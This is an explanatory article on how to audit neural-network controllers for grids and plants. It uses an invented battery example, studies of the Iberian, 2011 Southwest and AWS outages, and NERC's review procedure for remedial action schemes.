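# Auditing learned controllers whose logic cannot be written down as plain rules

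## What learned controllers are and why their logic is hard to state

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a piece of equipment and sends commands back to it. Power grids, process plants, buildings and aircraft depend on controllers. Engineers have mostly written their logic by hand, as formulas, tables and if-then rules, so another engineer can check it line by line. In a learned controller, a training procedure has fitted the mapping from measurements to commands, usually as a neural network, and there are no such lines to check. An auditor has to establish by other means whether the controller will behave acceptably. This matters for infrastructure, where faulty control logic has helped turn local faults into widespread failures.

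### The control loop

A thermostat has all the parts. A sensor measures the room's temperature, the controller compares the reading with a setpoint (the value somebody wants), and a command switches the heater. The heater warms the room, and that changes the next reading. Engineers call the whole circle, controller and physical system together, the closed loop. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write it as three equations, one step of time after another:

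y(t) = h(x(t), t)  
u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t), t)  
x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t)

Here x is the true state of the plant, y the measurement, r the setpoint and u the command. The plant's physics determines f, which nobody knows exactly. The controller is κ, which an engineer can write or training can fit.

Real plants use several layers of controllers. The lowest layer consists of simple regulating loops, mostly PID controllers, which compute a command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Supervisory logic above them chooses the setpoints. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) find four roles for a learned component in a building's control system: it can tune a PID loop, replace the loop, work alongside an optimising controller, or generate setpoints and schedules. An auditor should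 ask early which role the component has, because a poor setpoint reaches the equipment through a loop that an engineer tuned, while a poor valve command goes directly to the valve.

All of this is control logic, which turns measurements into continuous or routine commands. Protection logic is the set of rules that disconnect or shut down equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. In a boiler, control logic adjusts the burner throughout the day, while protection logic closes the fuel valve if the pressure gets too high, which may not happen for years. So far, engineers have used learned components mostly for control. Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, does not cover the use of neural networks in its dedicated safety systems at all.

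### An invented example: the 100 MW battery

The example from here on is an invented battery on a transmission grid. Once a second, a neural network receives five numbers: the local voltage, the grid frequency, the flow on a neighbouring line, the battery's state of charge (how full it is) and the electricity price. It returns one number, the battery's power, from −100 MW (charging) to +100 MW (discharging). The power may change by at most 20 MW per second, so a full reversal takes at least ten seconds. The network does not receive its previous command as an input, so it cannot keep to this limit by itself. A fixed line of ordinary code applied to the network's output enforces the limit.

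The neighbouring line has a 500 MW limit and a remedial action scheme (RAS), which automatically takes a set action, such as tripping a generator, when it detects a defined grid condition.

### How training produces a controller

The simpler method is imitation. Engineers record what an existing controller does in many situations, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs match the recorded commands. The existing controller is usually model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over a model's forecast of the plant. Solving that problem takes computing time, but a network trained on the solutions can approximate them quickly. Fink and colleagues list one such project, a network that imitates MPC for a cooling tower at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Nobody chose how an imitating network behaves in situations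 between or beyond its recorded examples.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no teacher, and Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains how it works. The state is a set of sensor readings plus the servers' load. The action is a setpoint for how much air the fans supply. The reward is a number that scores the result, here by energy and water use. The policy is the function from state to action, typically a neural network. Trying bad actions on live servers would be risky, so Meta's engineers trained the policy using a physics-based simulator. Starting from a recorded state, the program samples possible actions, the simulator predicts the next state and reward for each, and the best state-action pairs become new training data for the policy.

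With RL, the engineer writes the reward and the training finds the behaviour, which can go wrong in ways that seem obvious afterwards. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built an RL controller for chilled-water valves in hotels. They set to zero the term that rewarded using less energy than a target, because a closed valve would earn that reward while the guests became very uncomfortable. For the invented battery, the reward might be trading income minus a penalty whenever the line carries more than 500 MW. That reward is clear, but nobody could work out from it what power the battery will deliver on a windy Tuesday with the price at €80.

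### A neural network as a list of rules

Can anyone write down what such a network does? In the literal sense, yes, and exactly.

A network consists of small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, applies a simple function to z, and passes on the result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines as max(0, z). It turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The last layer adds up the values it receives.

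Here is a toy version of the battery's controller with only two inputs, the price p in euros per MWh and the line flow F in MW, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, p − 50)  
h₂ = max(0, F − 450)  
power = 2h₁ − 3h₂

Each unit is either off (its output is zero) or on. Two units give four combinations, and inside each combination the "max" disappears.

| If | then power = |
|---|---|
| p ≤ 50 and F ≤ 450 | 0 |
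| p > 50 and F ≤ 450 | 2p − 100 |
| p ≤ 50 and F > 450 | 1350 − 3F |
| p > 50 and F > 450 | 2p − 3F + 1250 |

At a price of €80 and a flow of 460 MW, the last row of the table and the network both give 30 MW. The table is exactly the same function as the network, written in a form that an engineer could read and object to.

Any ReLU network can also be written as a finite list of rules of the form "if these inequalities hold, apply this linear formula." For a given pattern of on and off units, each layer is a weighted sum of the one before, so the network's output is a single linear formula of its inputs. The conditions for that pattern are linear inequalities. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, and so at most 2ⁿ rules. Researchers use the same fact to convert networks into decision trees.

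### What "cannot be written down" means

The trouble starts with the length of the list. Give the battery's network its five inputs and one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, which is tiny by current standards. It has 449 weights and constants, and they fit on a page. Most of the 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns are impossible, because 64 flat boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into only so many pieces. The maximum is

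C(64,0) + C(64,1) + C(64,2) + C(64,3) + C(64,4) + C(64,5) = 8,303,633

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 64. That makes up to 8.3 million rules. A reviewer who read one a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would finish in about 69 years.

This is an upper limit, and a trained network may use far fewer pieces, particularly within the range of voltages and frequencies that a grid reaches. But real controllers often have more inputs and more layers. So "cannot be written down as plain rules" here means, more narrowly, that no faithful version, one that gives the same command for every input, is short enough for a person to review. Shorter, approximate versions may well exist, but an auditor who reads one is reviewing rules that give different commands from the real controller for some inputs.

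Large hand-written control programs are also long, but people can review them, partly because the quantities inside have names. A variable that stands for "line flow too high" appears in the design documents, and a reviewer can check that part of the program and move on to the next. The toy network above has this property only because its two units correspond to a high price and a heavily loaded line. Training does not favor units with such clear meanings. A typical unit in the battery's network would compute a weighted mixture of voltage, frequency, flow, charge and price, and pass it on if it exceeds some threshold. Engineers have no word for that quantity, and no physical law or operating manual specifies what it should be, so even twenty rules using such quantities would be hard to review.

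A controller's behavior over time also depends on the plant it controls. Even a short rule in plain words describes only what the controller does in a single step, and each command changes the next measurement. Fink and colleagues distinguish static properties, which concern one pass from input to output, from feedback-loop properties, which concern whole sequences of states.

The invented battery shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that each megawatt it discharges adds half a megawatt to the neighbouring line, which carries 470 MW when the battery is idle. Suppose also that two rules replace the network: if the measured flow is below 490 MW, the battery aims for +100 MW; otherwise it aims for zero. The limit of 20 MW per second still applies. If the flow readings are one second old, the battery climbs to 40 MW and then alternates between 20 and 40, and the line never carries more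 than 490 MW. If the readings are three seconds old, the battery reaches 80 MW before the first high reading arrives, and the line carries 510 MW, which is above its limit. The battery then drops back to zero and climbs again, repeating the cycle every nine seconds.

Both rules are the same in the two cases, and both look sensible. The delay, which is not part of either rule, caused the failure. Hand-written logic has this problem too. With two rules, an engineer can work through the seconds on paper, as above, but doing so is hopeless with a few million pieces.

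### What is in service, and how much it may do

How much this matters in practice depends on what learned controllers are allowed to do without human involvement. In 2026, they are allowed to do quite a lot in cooling and some things in chemical processing, but little autonomous control of the grid is well documented.

Google's data centres are a clear example of the step from advice to action. In 2016 a learned system began recommending cooling settings, which people then carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which sends commands itself. The operators had asked for this because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Every five minutes the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the effects of different combinations of actions. The software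 then searches these predictions for the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The local control system checks the commands again, and operators can switch back to the ordinary rules at any time. Because the networks predict how the plant will behave and the search chooses the command, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed RL. The label changes little for an auditor, since the command depends on trained weights either way.

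Meta's controller has set the airflow setpoint directly in one data-centre region since 2021. Meta has since extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). Meta's own figures from the pilot put the savings at 20% of fan energy and 4% of water. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures across the industry are not always comparable, and that other operators may learn little from them about their own sites.

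Ordinary buildings are further behind. The survey's strongest case is a pair of live experiments from 2022 in two commercial buildings, where an RL agent chose setpoints for the existing controllers and handed control back to the standard operating sequence when it had no safe action available. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues so far runs only "in shadow" on 104 units. The software logs what it would have done, while the old controller still operates the valves.

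*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that most industrial RL studies are done only in simulation. It examines an exception, a heating network in a research factory in Darmstadt. Every three minutes, the learned controller picks one of three settings for each of four devices, giving 81 possible commands, which override the supervisory rules in the plant's control computer. The local logic for pumps and valves stays in place. If the temperature of a buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C in production mode), the old rules take over. The controller ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation, even though the team had calibrated the simulator to within about 6% on energy use, which is a reason to doubt evidence that comes only from a simulator.

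Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* describes a field test in which an RL algorithm first controlled a chemical plant autonomously. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed the algorithm in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and ran the test with the manufacturer JSR. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents trained in a simulator before engineers introduced them in three phases. They are connected to the existing control system, so the plant's safety functions still apply. Yokogawa reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15%, but its detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. The only outside party in the announcement is Aramco, the customer.

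Work on learned voltage control for the grid began in simulation. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent on a standard model grid with 14 nodes. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, tested grids of up to 500 nodes and concluded that the technique did not yet consistently beat conventional methods. They noted that human operators did most of this work on real transmission systems. *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (2026) reports operational results for a method that learns off-line from historical grid data and then controls on-line.

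Grid operators are more cautious. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes control-room staff as traditionally hesitant about new automation, and lists the ability to take manual control among the conditions for accepting it. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lists forecasting and the detection of odd market prices as its current uses of machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One of the forecasts is each battery's state of charge. None of these tools sends commands to equipment, and ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of interpreting what the models do. The invented battery would go well beyond these uses, because it sets its own power every second.

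## How control and protection logic contributes to cascading failures

Equipment on a large grid routinely disconnects. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces the grid's reliability standards, counted 19,370 operations of protection systems in North America in 2024, about 53 a day (*2025 State of Reliability*, 2025). Nearly all of them put a line or a generator out of service for a while without cutting power to customers. Cascading failures are the rare exceptions, in which each loss of equipment makes the next more likely. They often move faster than people can react, so automatic logic carries out many of the steps in a cascade.

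### How a local fault spreads

Suppose four parallel lines carry 225 MW each into a city. Each line has a relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when its measurement crosses a limit, here 400 MW. If one line fails, its power moves at once to the other three, which then carry 300 MW each, and the city keeps its supply. Grid operators try to keep the whole system able to survive the loss of any single element, a condition called N-1 security. If a second line fails before anyone has reacted, the remaining two carry 450 MW each. Both relays then correctly trip to keep their lines from overheating, and the city loses all 900 MW.

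Suppose someone typed 280 MW instead of 400 into one of the relays. At 225 MW the mistake has no effect, possibly for years. The first time another line fails, this relay trips at 300 MW, the remaining two lines rise to 450 MW and trip as well, and the city loses power after a single fault that the design allowed for. Engineers call such a defect a hidden failure. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994), gave each type of hidden failure a "region of vulnerability", inside which an abnormal condition can expose the defect. The region's size depends largely on the relay's settings. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* lists 33 types, covering special protection systems (the older name for remedial action schemes) as well as ordinary relays.

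Two automatic schemes can counteract each other even when neither has a defect, because each responds to a measurement that the other changes. In the example of the invented battery, the RAS trips a generator because the neighbouring line carries more than 500 MW, and the flow falls. The battery's controller receives the lower reading and discharges the battery, which fills the line again.

The number of devices that share a setting also matters. One rooftop solar inverter, the electronic unit that connects the panels to the grid, might supply 3 kW, too little for its loss to affect the grid noticeably. If a million of them switch off at the same voltage, the grid loses 3,000 MW almost at once. Large consumers can cause jumps of similar size. In 2025, data centres twice initiated load reductions of more than 1,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) report on NERC's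 latest annual review.

Finally, the right response to one problem can make another worse. Operators who reduce the flow on long lines to calm an oscillation also raise the voltage, as happened in Spain in 2025.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the loss at over 30 GW and the number of people affected at 55 million. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two operators outside the affected area. The panel's report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as the first European blackout in which the voltage was too high.

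An alternating-current grid carries active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which only sustains the electric and magnetic fields in the equipment. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, and a surplus raises the voltage nearby. A long line produces reactive power when it carries little current and consumes it when it carries a lot. Generators can absorb a surplus, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect and disconnect.

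The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably from 10:30. According to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*, there were two periods of oscillation in the last half-hour before the blackout, with power surging back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their common protocol, and the oscillations died down. But the measures also reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The oscillations had also lowered the voltage at times, and operators had disconnected shunt reactors to support it. That made sense at the time, but it left less capacity to absorb reactive power later. By 12:32, according to Power Magazine's account of the final report, the oscillations had subsided and the voltage had settled below 420 kV on a grid with a nominal voltage of 400 kV.

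The rest of the cascade took less than a minute and a half. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, so their control logic kept reactive power in a constant ratio to active power, regardless of voltage. If the ratio were 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) absorbed for every 100 MW, a cut of 500 MW would remove 100 Mvar of absorption when the grid needed more of it. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons. Net load on the distribution grids rose by roughly 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar units tripped on overvoltage protection. These changes further reduced the power flowing through some transmission lines, and the voltage rose further.

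Then the large trips began. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* supplies the last time in this table.

| Time | Event | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12:32 | Operators damp the oscillations, and the voltage rises | Human action under a protocol |
| Before 12:32 | Operators disconnect shunt reactors and later connect some; about 58% of capacity is in service at 12:32 | Human action |
| From 12:32:00 | Renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power | Control logic, with voltage control missing |
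| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, and 355 MW is lost | Protection logic |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz | Protection logic |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces | Protection logic |
| From 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe; automatic schemes shed load | Protection logic |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | Protection logic |
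| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the system collapses | Protection logic |

The three generator trips removed 2,010 MW of generation in 20 seconds. An early analysis by the Electric Power Research Institute, EPRI (2025), found that Spain and Portugal had enough reserve for a loss of about 2,000 MW, so the lost generation alone does not explain the collapse. The disconnected generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each trip raised the voltage for the plants still running. Load shedding could not stop this because it is designed to correct falling frequency. Disconnecting consumers reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

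The relays were partly at fault. The panel found many protection settings that departed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. But it also found that the highest operating voltage Spain permits, 435 kV (Portugal's limit is 420 kV), is close to the voltage at which plants disconnect. Even a correctly set relay would therefore have had a small margin.

The grid lacked adequate voltage control. Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Conventional plants had to match a reactive-power reference at least 75% of the time, but the rules did not specify their dynamic behaviour or set any economic consequence for missing the target. Some plants missed it, and even a plant that met it could fail to absorb reactive power at the critical moment. Operators had to switch the remaining shunt reactors by hand and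 ran out of time. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said that the problem was voltage control and not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That fits the sequence of events, since a fixed power factor is a choice about control. Bialek traces the direct cause one step further back, to overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability.

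*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces a section of the final report on the blackout, which puts Spain's voltage above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds. The official scale for grading incidents counts only excursions of more than 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had no high-voltage violation that day, even though high voltage caused the blackout.

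### The US Southwest, September 2011

Protection schemes that nobody had studied together played a larger part in the blackout of 8 September 2011, which cut off about 2.7 million customers in Southern California, Arizona and Baja California. The US federal energy regulator (FERC) and NERC investigated the blackout jointly and reconstructed more than 100 events that occurred within 11 minutes (FERC and NERC, 2012).

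The 2011 Pacific Southwest blackout started when a single 500 kV line from Arizona towards San Diego faulted and tripped during maintenance work, according to *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (Mirheydar, 2012). The system should have survived the loss of this line, which had tripped as recently as July without causing a cascade. This time the power moved onto lower-voltage equipment further north and overloaded two transformers at the Coachella Valley substation, owned by the Imperial Irrigation District, a local utility.

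A transformer can withstand some overload for a while. These two had an emergency rating of 110% of their normal rating, and their relays tripped them at 127%. Both tripped within 40 seconds of the first fault, before operators could reduce the load. The guideline that the inquiry recommends sets the minimum relay setting at 150% of the nameplate rating or 115% of the highest emergency rating, whichever is greater. If the nameplate and normal ratings are the same, the 127% setting just clears the second threshold, which is 126.5%, but falls well short of the first.

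More lines, transformers and generators tripped, and the power flowing to San Diego shifted onto one corridor, Path 44, near the San Onofre nuclear station. An automatic separation scheme there detected the excessive loading and disconnected the corridor. Both nuclear units shut down, and San Diego and Baja California lost power. Southern California Edison, which owned the scheme, had classified it as a "Safety Net" for severe and improbable events. Neither Edison nor any of the other affected companies had studied how its operation would affect the wider grid.

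That omission also affected normal operation. The official flow limits for the first line and for Path 44 were invalid that day because the companies had not studied and coordinated the effect of the protection schemes. Operators who kept to those limits were relying on figures that did not reflect how the grid would actually behave.

### A race between two programs: AWS, October 2025

Software services can fail in a similar way. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an outage in the company's Northern Virginia region that began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The outage started in the automation behind DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Programs find the database through DNS, which translates names into network addresses.

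One component, the Planner, keeps producing new plans for which addresses the directory should hold. Another, the Enactor, puts them into effect. AWS ran three independent Enactors so that the service could recover if something failed. Two of them are called A and B below.

1. Enactor A picks up a plan and checks, once, that it is newer than the plan last applied. It is.
2. A then meets unusual delays and works through its list slowly, while the Planner issues many newer plans.
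3. Enactor B applies one of the newer plans quickly and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than its own.
4. A reaches the database's entry and overwrites B's plan with its own outdated one. Its earlier check no longer holds, but A does not repeat it.
5. B's clean-up deletes the outdated plan, which is now the live one, and the database has no addresses left.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. The deletion also left the directory in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair it by hand.

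Engineers restored the DNS records after a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for almost twelve more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to re-establish its leases on them, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and were queued again. It made no progress until engineers, who had no established recovery procedure, throttled the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, automatic health checks, which act as protection logic here, tested new servers whose network settings had not arrived. The checks failed even though the equipment was healthy, and working capacity was taken out of service. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic failover.

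The same account includes a smaller failure involving a fallback. AWS's support site had a bypass in case one of its subsystems failed to respond successfully. The subsystem responded with invalid answers, so the bypass never took effect and the site locked out legitimate users.

AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic over many servers, can remove when health checks fail.

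### How often protection goes wrong

A misoperation occurs when a relay trips without good cause or fails to trip when it should. Designers have tended to favour relays that never miss a fault, even if they sometimes trip unnecessarily. In 2024 NERC recorded 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations, or 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. The rate varies widely by region. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives 4.55% for the western grid, while the rate calculated from NERC's figures for the Northeast is 12.3%.

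The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from ReliabilityFirst, another of NERC's regional bodies, defines the misoperation rate as misoperations divided by all operations. The rate can therefore rise when there are fewer correct operations, even if misoperations don't increase. NERC says this partly explains the Northeast's rate. Flooding, repeated faults on the same equipment and one company's new reporting criteria also added misoperations there.

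Incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes of misoperations across North America. In the West, incorrect settings account for 41% and relay failures for 14%. ReliabilityFirst attributes 39% of its region's cases to human error and 44% to equipment failure. So engineers often enter wrong settings even when a colleague can read the logic. A NERC working group is preparing a detailed analysis of the 2025 misoperations, focused on the two leading causes (NERC, 2026). A revised standard for protection settings, PRC-024-4, was due to take effect on 1 October 2026, according to Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2026).

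Misoperations turn up far more often in serious events. Of 60 transmission-related events that met NERC's reporting criteria in 2024, 34 involved a misoperation, or 57%, against 66% the year before. It is tempting to conclude that misoperations caused more than half of them. But an event with many trips has many chances to include a bad one. If each operation goes wrong independently with a probability of 5.6%, then an event with 15 operations includes at least one misoperation with probability

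1 − (1 − 0.056)¹⁵ ≈ 0.58

which is about the share that NERC found. Real misoperations are not independent, and the events may have had more or fewer than 15 operations. Still, the 57% by itself does not say how many of those events would have stayed small with perfect relays.

The higher figure also in circulation, that hidden relay failures play a part in 75% of major disturbances, overstates its source, *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, an article by researchers at Virginia Tech and Cornell. The article cites a study of significant disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 to 1988, and says protective relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of them. That wording can include relays that tripped correctly. The article calls a hidden defect "a common scenario" but does not attribute 75% of disturbances to hidden defects. The data are also almost forty years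 old.

Other counts support the general point, though not the specific number. *An Importance Sampling Application* (Bae and Thorp, 1998) reports that false trips were involved in three of the five most recent major disturbances in the western grid. According to Power Magazine, NERC later told the industry that protection had been a causal factor in nearly 45% of the larger disturbances of 2007 and had contributed to every major one since 1965.

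### The case for protection

Grids would not be safer with fewer relays. More than 94% of the operations in 2024 were correct, and a correct operation keeps a fault from destroying equipment or spreading. In the Iberian blackout, protective trips completed the collapse in Spain and Portugal but also protected nearly everyone else. T&D World points out that protective devices kept the loss of synchronism from moving deeper into Europe, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of the European system.

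Investigators tend to look first at causes other than control and protection logic. FERC and NERC traced the 2011 blackout primarily to weak operations planning and to operators' poor knowledge of conditions on neighbouring grids. Before the first line tripped, the system was not N-1 secure, meaning able to withstand the loss of any single component. With better forecasts, the companies could have started extra generation beforehand, and the relays might never have reached their limits. The regional coordinator had the authority to direct the other grid operators but issued no directives during the 11-minute cascade.

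This is a fair objection to blaming the relays, but the protection logic still contributed. Planners in 2011 got their limits wrong partly because they left the protection schemes out of their studies, and so did not find out what the automatic logic would do.

### What an audit has to examine

In all three cases, investigators could later identify the rule involved: a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, a trip at 127%, and a check that ran only once. None of these would have alarmed a reviewer who read it on its own, so even readable logic can't be audited by reading alone. An auditor who can't read a controller's logic has to find the same kinds of fault from its behaviour.

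The auditor of the invented battery needs to check more than whether it earns money and keeps the line below 500 MW on ordinary days. Its behaviour matters most under stress, such as when several lines are out, the voltage is unusual or a reading is three seconds old, and its training data may barely contain these conditions. The auditor also needs to know how the battery affects quantities outside its objective. Its reward concerns trading income and line flow, but every change in its power also alters the local voltage.

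The audit should also cover other automatic equipment. The auditor needs a list of every scheme that measures something the battery changes, or changes something the battery measures, with its settings and delays. The first to list is the remedial action scheme (RAS) on the neighbouring line. It has its own review rules, but a review under them will not show how the battery responds after the RAS has acted, so someone has to simulate the two together.

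If the owner buys ten of these batteries, they will probably all run the same trained network. A reading that switches one battery from full discharge to full charge could then switch all ten, causing a combined swing of 2,000 MW in ten seconds. The three generator trips in Spain removed about as much power in twenty seconds. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and auditing each battery separately would miss it.

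The time scale affects how an auditor words a requirement, because a controller can meet a limit on an average, or a duty to comply 75% of the time, and still fail in the worst minute of the year. If a person has to step in, the auditor should compare how long that takes with how fast the failure develops. In Spain, 26 seconds passed between the Granada transformer tripping and the final collapse. Any fallback needs testing with wrong data as well as missing data, and staff need a procedure for restarting the controller after a fallback takes over.

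The grid around the controller will also change. According to Enlit, ENTSO-E's report warns that technical rules can become outdated and recommends that authorities regularly check them against the system's current needs. Audit results can become outdated too, since a new wind farm near the battery can make last year's findings wrong even if the controller's weights have not changed.

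## How hand-written control logic is audited

Remedial action schemes are a good example of how engineers audit hand-written logic, because owners across North America check them using one written procedure. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, count 552 schemes, just over half of them in the western grid in 2016.

That common procedure is fairly recent. In 2007 the federal regulator, FERC, declined to approve an earlier version. It called that version a "fill-in-the-blank" standard because it left regional bodies to write the review procedures, and nobody had yet submitted any. Henneberg and Erwin report that every region was using its own process. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), the order that approved the present standard, gave the industry about three years to prepare.

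### From the owner's drawings to approval

The standard itself is NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, usually known by its number, PRC-012-2. These are its main steps:

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit documents | Owner | Before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service, or an old one retires |
| Review the scheme | Reliability coordinator | Four full calendar months, or an agreed schedule |
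| Evaluate it against the current grid | Planning coordinator | At least every five full calendar years |
| Analyse an operation, or a failure to operate | Owner | 120 full calendar days, or an agreed schedule |
| Submit a plan to correct a deficiency | Owner | Six full calendar months |
| Test the working scheme | Owner | At least every six full calendar years, or twelve if its impact is limited |
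| Update the database | Reliability coordinator | At least every twelve full calendar months |

The owner's package includes maps, wiring drawings, the conditions the scheme should remedy, the actions it takes and the settings that control it. The owner also summarises the studies behind the design, with their dates and the grid conditions assumed, and shows that the scheme will not interfere with other protection and control systems.

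The reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid over a wide area, then reviews the package. NERC chose it because it can see neighbouring grids and is less likely than the companies involved to have a business interest in the scheme. NERC recommends a panel with experience in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. The reviewers check the timing, the effects of a wrong operation and whether the logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". For a hand-written scheme, someone can check the logic by comparing the design document with the program. The owner must resolve every problem the reviewers find before the scheme goes into service, and the coordinator makes the final decision.

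### When one part fails

Engineers call a scheme's ability to operate when the grid needs it dependability, and its ability to stay idle when nothing is wrong security. NERC requires the owner to examine both by assuming that a single component has failed.

For dependability, the grid must still meet its performance requirements if one component fails when the scheme should act. Suppose a fault would make a power plant unstable, and the scheme prevents this by tripping one of the plant's generating units. If a single relay failure can leave that unit connected, the design does not pass. The owner can duplicate the relay, add a different automatic action as a backup, or have the scheme control more equipment than it needs. A scheme that has to shed 300 MW might control four blocks of 100 MW, so that it still sheds enough if one block does not respond. Shedding all four must then be harmless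 too.

To check security, the owner assumes that one malfunctioning component triggers the scheme when it isn't needed. The grid must then remain stable, without cascading outages, and equipment loadings and voltages must stay within their limits.

Reducing missed events can increase false trips, and vice versa. Suppose each detector gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, in either direction and independently of the others. With two detectors, either of which can trip the scheme, the chance of missing a real event falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a false trip rises to about 2%. With three detectors and a rule that two must agree, both chances are about 0.03%, which is why designers like voting. These figures assume independent errors, so voting doesn't help if a technician has typed the same wrong setting into all three detectors.

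Schemes designated "limited impact" are exempt from both tests. The coordinator can give a scheme this label if neither a false operation nor a failure to operate could cause or contribute to cascading, instability or voltage collapse. The label matters, as a similar one did in 2011, when nobody had studied the wider effects of a separation scheme that Southern California Edison classified as a "Safety Net". Under PRC-012-2, the owner can only propose the designation, and the planning coordinator has to check it again in every periodic evaluation. However, some older schemes received the label automatically because two regions had already put them in a similar category.

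### After the scheme goes into service

The planning coordinator, which studies how the grid will perform in future years, repeats much of the analysis at least every five years. It checks whether the scheme still solves the original problem, whether the scheme interacts badly with other equipment, and whether the grid can still withstand a single failure in the scheme. It does not inspect the wiring again. A scheme can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. For example, if it sheds the load on certain lines and that load has grown, a false operation now disconnects more customers than the original study allowed for.

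Whenever the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has to establish whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether the response solved the problem, and whether it had any bad side effects. The last two questions are worth asking even after a correct operation, because a scheme can do what its designer intended and still make the grid worse.

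If the owner finds a deficiency, it has six months to submit a corrective plan. This period follows the 120 days allowed for the analysis, so about ten months can pass between a failure and a plan. Henneberg and Erwin note that the standard sets no deadline for finishing the repair, because each plan contains its own timetable. Grid operators may restrict flows in the meantime, which gives the owner a reason to hurry.

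In the functional test, engineers feed known conditions into the scheme and compare its actions with the expected ones, using the settings and logic that are in service. They may test the scheme in segments, for example by confirming that a reading travels from a relay to the scheme's controller, that the controller processes it correctly, and that the right command comes out. A correct operation during a real event counts as a test of the parts involved. The six-year interval is longer than the one or two years that some regions used before. NERC describes it as a balance between the cost of testing and the risk from undiscovered faults.

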